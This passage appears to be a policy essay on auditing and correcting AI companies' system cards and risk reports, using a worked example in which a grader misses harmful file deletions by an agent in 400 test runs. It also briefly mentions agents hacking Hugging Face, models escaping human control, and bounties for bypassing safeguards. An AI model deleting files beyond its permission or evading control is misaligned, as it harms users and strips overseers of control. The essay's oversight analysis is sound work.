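Even where the law punishes false statements, companies have to arrange for someone to check their reports, and one arrangement won't suit every claim in a system card. A reader can refute a wrong proof without the company's help, but can't correct a wrong count of harmful actions if the company keeps the transcripts private.

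| Claim | Who can find an error | Least access needed | Who should decide | Notice that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An output anyone can check, such as a proof or code | Any competent reader | The output itself | The company | Correction if it can repair the output, otherwise withdrawal |
| A score for a released model | Anyone who can buy access | The tested version, the test settings and the number of runs | The benchmark's owner, or the company for its own tests | Correction giving both scores |
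| A score for an unreleased or retired model | The company or an auditor | The stored answers and how they were marked, or a supervised rerun | An auditor | Correction, or an expression of concern if the records are gone |
| A safety property measured in internal tests | An auditor, or staff who saw the tests | A random sample of transcripts and the grading instructions | An auditor on the number, the board on what to do about the model | Expression of concern, then a correction or a retraction of the claim |
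| A company-wide judgement, such as "risk is low" | Standing auditors, employees, regulators | The full argument, internal data and interviews | The company, with a right for the auditor to publish its disagreement | Dated revision with reasons, or a retraction if a key premise was false |

A company can safely decide whether to correct or retract its own proofs and code because everyone can see a bad decision. If OpenAI had refused to withdraw its three flawed manuscripts, any specialist could have pointed to the wrong sign.

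Scores for retired models can still be checked fairly easily if the company plans ahead. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about two terabytes, which fits on one hard drive, and the answers to a 500-question benchmark take up far less. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of every publicly released model for as long as the company exists. A company that does this can rerun an old test while an auditor watches, so a model's retirement is not a good reason for its scores to be uncheckable.

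An auditor's decision has little effect if readers of the system card never see it. Before the audit starts, the company could agree by contract to put a link next to any affected claim, within a fixed number of days, to the notice the auditor issues. This would give the auditor something like a journal editor's power to attach a notice to a paper.

Company-wide judgements are the hardest to correct because they are often too vague to disprove. Cotra considers the companies' current safety claims "far too high-level and imprecise" for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. But readers can find some faults in such judgements without access to confidential information. METR (2026) reviewed the February 2026 risk report and criticised Anthropic's argument for overlooking the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. A careful reader of the public text could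 have raised the same point. Six months later, that possibility was the main question in Anthropic's next report. Publishing the argument is therefore worthwhile even when much of the evidence has to stay private.

### Four harmful runs in 400

To illustrate the fourth row of the table, suppose a company tests whether its model, working as an agent, takes harmful actions such as deleting files it should leave alone. A grading program marks 4 of 400 test runs, or 1%, as harmful. The company's policy is to release a model only if the rate is below 2%, so it releases this one and reports the result in the system card.

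An auditor then reads a random 100 of the 396 runs graded clean and finds harmful actions in two. If the unread runs contain harmful actions at the same rate, the grader missed about 396 × 2/100, or 8. Adding the original 4 gives about 12 harmful runs in 400, or 3%.

That estimate is rough, since the auditor has seen only two misgraded runs. The 95% confidence interval for the number the grader missed is 2 to 25, which puts the total between 6 and 29, or 1.5% to about 7%. The low end is under the company's limit. If the grader had missed only three runs, the true total would be 7 and the model would pass, but an auditor reading 100 would find two or more of the three about one time in six. The two transcripts are a good reason to doubt the result, but they do not prove that the model failed.

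Some uncertainty would also remain however carefully the runs were reread, because 400 runs are only a sample of what the model might do. If the true rate of harmful runs were exactly 2%, a perfectly graded test would still show four or fewer about one time in ten. The company would have needed to see three or fewer to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 2%, so the original result was weaker evidence than it looked even before anyone found a grading error.

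The auditor should show the company the two transcripts at once. The company may object that the model had permission to delete those files, so two people who don't know how the grader marked the runs should judge them. If they agree with the auditor, the company should publish an interim warning within days:

> An auditor found 2 harmful runs among 100 that we had graded as clean. The 1% rate in this section is probably too low, and the correct rate may be above our 2% limit. We are regrading all 400 runs and will publish the result by 20 March.

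The company then has 296 unread runs to regrade, and it should recheck the original four in case the grader was too strict. At ten minutes each, the 296 would take one person about 49 hours, or twice that if two people read every run. A team of five could finish within a week. The auditor can add a few known harmful runs without telling the readers, to measure how many they miss.

If the regrading finds at most one more harmful run, the total is six or seven, so the model still passes and a correction is enough. If it finds two or more, the total is at least eight and the model has not met the limit. The company should then retract its claim that the model met the limit, but it can leave the rest of the system card in place.

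Suppose the readers find five more, for a total of 11, or 2.75%. The company might object that a model with a true rate of 2% would produce 11 or more harmful runs nearly one time in five. This is correct, but the company didn't worry about chance when the count was 4 and favoured release. It can run a larger test, but it should retract the old claim without waiting for the result. It should also fix the number of new runs in advance, so that it can't stop as soon as the result looks good. If the rate stayed at 2.75% over 2,000 new runs, the 95% interval would be roughly 2.1% to 3.6%.

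The company also has to find out why the grader failed. If it missed harmful actions that the model carried out through a script, the company needs to recheck every other test that used the same grader and allowed scripts.

The last step is to review the release. The model is already on sale, but if the company had graded the test properly, its own policy would have ruled out releasing it. The company could require a person to approve every deletion, return customers to the previous model, or keep selling the model as it is and explain why 2.75% is acceptable. The board, or a committee without the people who approved the release, should make this choice and publish its reasons. Quietly raising the limit to 3% would be the worst option, because readers of the next system card would see a model that passed.

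### Reviews that arrive after the next model

All this takes a few weeks if an auditor is already at work, but readers have waited much longer for an outside check of a risk report. Anthropic published its August 2026 report on the 14th, judging by the date of a commentary that appeared the next day, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

| Anthropic's report | Published | METR's review | Days |
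|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 February 2026 | 12 March 2026 | 29 |
| August risk report, misalignment | 14 August 2026 | 20 October 2026 | 67 |
| August risk report, automated research | 14 August 2026 | 5 November 2026 | 83 |

During those 83 days, METR also published evaluations of two new Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, and four days later it published one of Claude Mythos 5.2. The two Mythos evaluations appeared 69 days apart. If the strongest model changes every 69 days and a review takes 83 days, the company will always have replaced the model by the time the review is finished.

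METR can review a model faster when it does so in less depth. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to the model, scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and one interview. Even a quick review can be published late. METR (2026) dated its observations about Mythos 5.2 to 23 September but did not publish them until 9 November. By then it had finished its larger study of Anthropic, and it referred readers to that study for its broader view.

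**Standing auditors** save the weeks that an outside team spends arranging access and learning how the company works. They can also examine a model before it is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught problems like OpenAI's agents hacking Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it has been working towards becoming an embedded evaluator, but its point about timing is hard to dispute. However, standing auditors give up some of their independence.

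**Deadlines** work well for steps that need no further investigation, such as publishing a warning once two readers have confirmed an error. They work badly for the investigation itself, because an auditor who runs out of time will check less. A deadline would also help with the company's review of an auditor's draft. The company might get ten business days to request redactions, after which the auditor could publish without any disputed passages. Such a deadline would not have helped much in the August case, because METR's team was still working until a week before publication.

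With **automatic expiry**, a finding lapses under conditions set in advance, even if nobody has found an error in it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading "within days or weeks". They propose that every finding state its assumptions and lapse when a key one stops being true. A "low" rating might lapse when the company deploys a model that scores above a stated level, when its monitoring covers less than a stated share of internal use, or after six months, whichever comes first.

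Some claims already have limits of this kind, though readers may not notice them. Anthropic's February report covered only Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. By the time METR published its review in May, Anthropic had given selected partners the stronger Claude Mythos Preview, and METR noted in a footnote that neither the report nor the review applied to that model. In its 2025 pilot report, by contrast, Anthropic argued, according to METR, that its assessment would also hold for future models within a specified scope. A wide scope saves work, but someone has to check whether each new model falls within it.

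An expiry condition does little if the company chooses one that is unlikely to fail, or if nobody checks whether it still holds. Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off on its contractors' platforms for about eleven months while the company believed that it had adequate safeguards. Making the rating depend on working filters would have changed nothing, because nobody knew they were off. Brundage and colleagues therefore combine expiry with automated monitoring. Anthropic would probably have found the gap on the first day if a program had sent a harmless test message through every platform daily and raised an alarm when the filter did not respond.

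**Reports written to be updated** make each review smaller. The August report has 186 pages, and Mowshowitz found that almost all of what he has to read in each new edition is meaningfully new. An auditor who faces a new document of that size has to start again. If a company gave each claim a number, a date, a list of evidence and a current status, an auditor could review only the claims that changed. The report would still need a full review now and then, because a series of small changes can make its argument inconsistent.

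Expiry conditions are the easiest of these remedies to adopt, and a company could add them to its next report. But they only specify when readers should stop relying on a claim. Quickly replacing the claim with a better one requires auditors who are already inside the company.

### Revisable safety cases

A **safety case** is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have written them for decades. In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI*, Carmen Cârlan, Francesca Gomez and colleagues (2024) proposed that AI developers keep their safety cases up to date with partly automated tools, an idea they adapted from self-driving cars. The developer links each claim to measurements that should stay within set bounds. When a measurement goes out of bounds, the software flags the claim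 and every conclusion that depends on it.

In the 400-run example, the company might have argued that harmful actions are rare and that its monitoring stops 90% of them. At the original rate of 1%, one run in 1,000 would involve a harmful action that nobody stopped, and at the corrected rate of 2.75%, nearly three in 1,000 would. A conventional system card could contain the corrected rate in one chapter and the old conclusion in another, whereas a linked safety case would show that the conclusion needs to be reviewed.

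The software can't check whether the original argument was sound. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case was about a year old. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case had missed the dangers that led to the crash, and that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. Updating the safety case more often would not have helped unless someone had questioned that assumption.

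Cotra's objection is that the science of controlling AI is too young for structured cases. She would rather have outside investigators form hypotheses about the risk and look for evidence in many ways than have them try to prove or disprove a company's argument. She is probably right when the question is whether a model would try to escape human control, because nobody knows which measurements to trust. For narrower questions, such as whether a filter runs on every platform, companies could write a revisable safety case now.

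### Telling the public more

METR has published a proposal for keeping the public better informed about the risk that people lose control of advanced AI. According to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, METR broadly argues that developers should disclose more about how they train their models and what their internal models can do, including models they never sell. If a fact is too sensitive to publish, developers could give it to a government body, outside researchers or a trusted intermediary.

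Regular reports of results from a company's best internal model would help correction because people can find errors only in what the company has told someone. With those results, an evaluator could notice when a published risk rating rested on a weaker model.

METR acknowledges that such a rule might encourage developers to avoid discovering risks, since they would not have to report what they had never looked for. One answer is to require particular tests and make companies report that they ran them, as regulators do for medicines. A skipped test would then leave a visible gap in the company's report. This works only for dangers somebody has already thought to test for.

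### Error bounties

Software companies have long paid outsiders who find security flaws, and AI companies do the same for flaws in their models' safeguards. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each offered up to $25,000 for a method that reliably got past their protections against biological misuse. An error bounty would pay people who find mistakes in a published report.

In 2024 Malte Elson of the University of Bern and his colleagues launched ERROR, a programme that pays researchers to check published scientific papers and pays them more if they find serious errors. A check begins only after the paper's authors agree, because the reviewers usually need their data and code.

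For AI reports, a fund that the company doesn't control should decide what counts as an error, since the company could save money and avoid embarrassment by rejecting claims. A bounty on the text alone would catch swapped captions, impossible scores and contradictions between chapters. The reader who noticed two mislabelled charts in the Claude Mythos Preview card would at least have received a ruling. Bounty hunters would need transcripts to find errors like the one in the 400-run example. The company could perhaps give them a random sample with anything dangerous removed.

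Bounties can attract many worthless claims, because a language model can write a plausible complaint in seconds. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their bug bounty in January 2026 after AI-written reports overwhelmed them. Requiring a small deposit, which the fund would return for any claim made in good faith, would discourage most worthless claims.

### A shared register of corrections

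No one appears to keep an equivalent of the Retraction Watch database for AI companies' reports, so anyone who wants to know which published scores have changed has to check every system card for a changelog. The AI Incident Database, a public collection dating from 2020, records harm involving AI systems rather than errors in companies' reports about them.

The Iraqi Arabic leaderboard run by Alseelawi and Aljumaily shows how a register could work on a small scale. Each result identifies the model version, the question set and the testing software, and a person has to approve it before it appears. The team retracts a result only if the measurement failed. If it retests a model with better software, it marks the old result as superseded. An industry-wide register should make the same distinction, so readers can tell whether a company's score changed because the old one was wrong or because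 the test improved.

An organisation that already collects benchmark scores, such as Epoch AI, could start a register of corrections from public changelogs without asking anyone's permission. The register would miss silent edits unless somebody had kept the earlier version. If customers began to consult it, the companies would have some reason to supply their own entries.

### Secrets, attackers and scarce auditors

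Companies object that competitors will learn their secrets. Anthropic, for example, considers details of its computing power and training commercially sensitive. Auditors create a new way for such details to leak. According to METR (2026), attackers stole a key in March 2026 that let them use public models at METR's expense, and in May others tried to reach its internal data through an access point it had accidentally exposed. METR believes that neither group obtained anything sensitive, but it called both incidents near misses and increased its spending on security. It also limits what its staff know by sorting information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it under a code name (METR, 2026).

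The objection applies much more to audits than to the notices that follow them. The interim warning in the 400-run example contains nothing that a competitor could use. A company can nearly always publish the old number, the new number and how the change affects its conclusions, even when it has to withhold the cause.

A notice about a broken safeguard can help an attacker, though. Security researchers usually tell the software's maker privately and publish after a fixed period, often 90 days, or sooner if the maker repairs the flaw. AI companies could do the same. Until the repair is ready, they could warn readers that a particular risk rating is under review without describing the weakness. After the repair, danger to the public is no longer a reason to delay the full notice.

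The shortage of auditors limits all these proposals except perhaps the register. *The situation we are in* quotes a statement that METR and similar groups are "woefully under-resourced" and struggling to read and answer all of developers' safety claims. METR's study of Anthropic's research took the equivalent of two and a half people, and Anthropic's August report covered four kinds of threat. If five companies each had four such studies under way at all times, the work would take 50 people.

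Fifty auditors is a small number by the standards of financial auditing, and money may not be the main obstacle to hiring them. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. At an assumed cost of $500,000 per person per year, that would pay 50 people for nearly three years, although METR has other plans for the money. People who understand these models well enough to audit them are harder to find, and AI companies want to hire them too. Until there are more such people, it makes sense to use auditors for unreleased models, internal safety tests and company-wide judgements, and to leave proofs and scores for released models to ordinary readers.

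A company that admits its mistakes gives critics more to criticize than one that keeps quiet. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's August report contained alarming information which the company "did not have to disclose", and he thought somewhat better of the company as a result. Some readers will be less generous, and a register that only counted corrections would add to the disadvantage of admitting mistakes. Suppose auditors check 200 claims at one company and find 10 errors, and check 20 at another and find 4. The first company has more corrections, but its error rate is 5% and the other's is 20%. A register should therefore list how many claims outsiders were able to check at each company, and mark companies that allowed no checks as unchecked rather than error-free.
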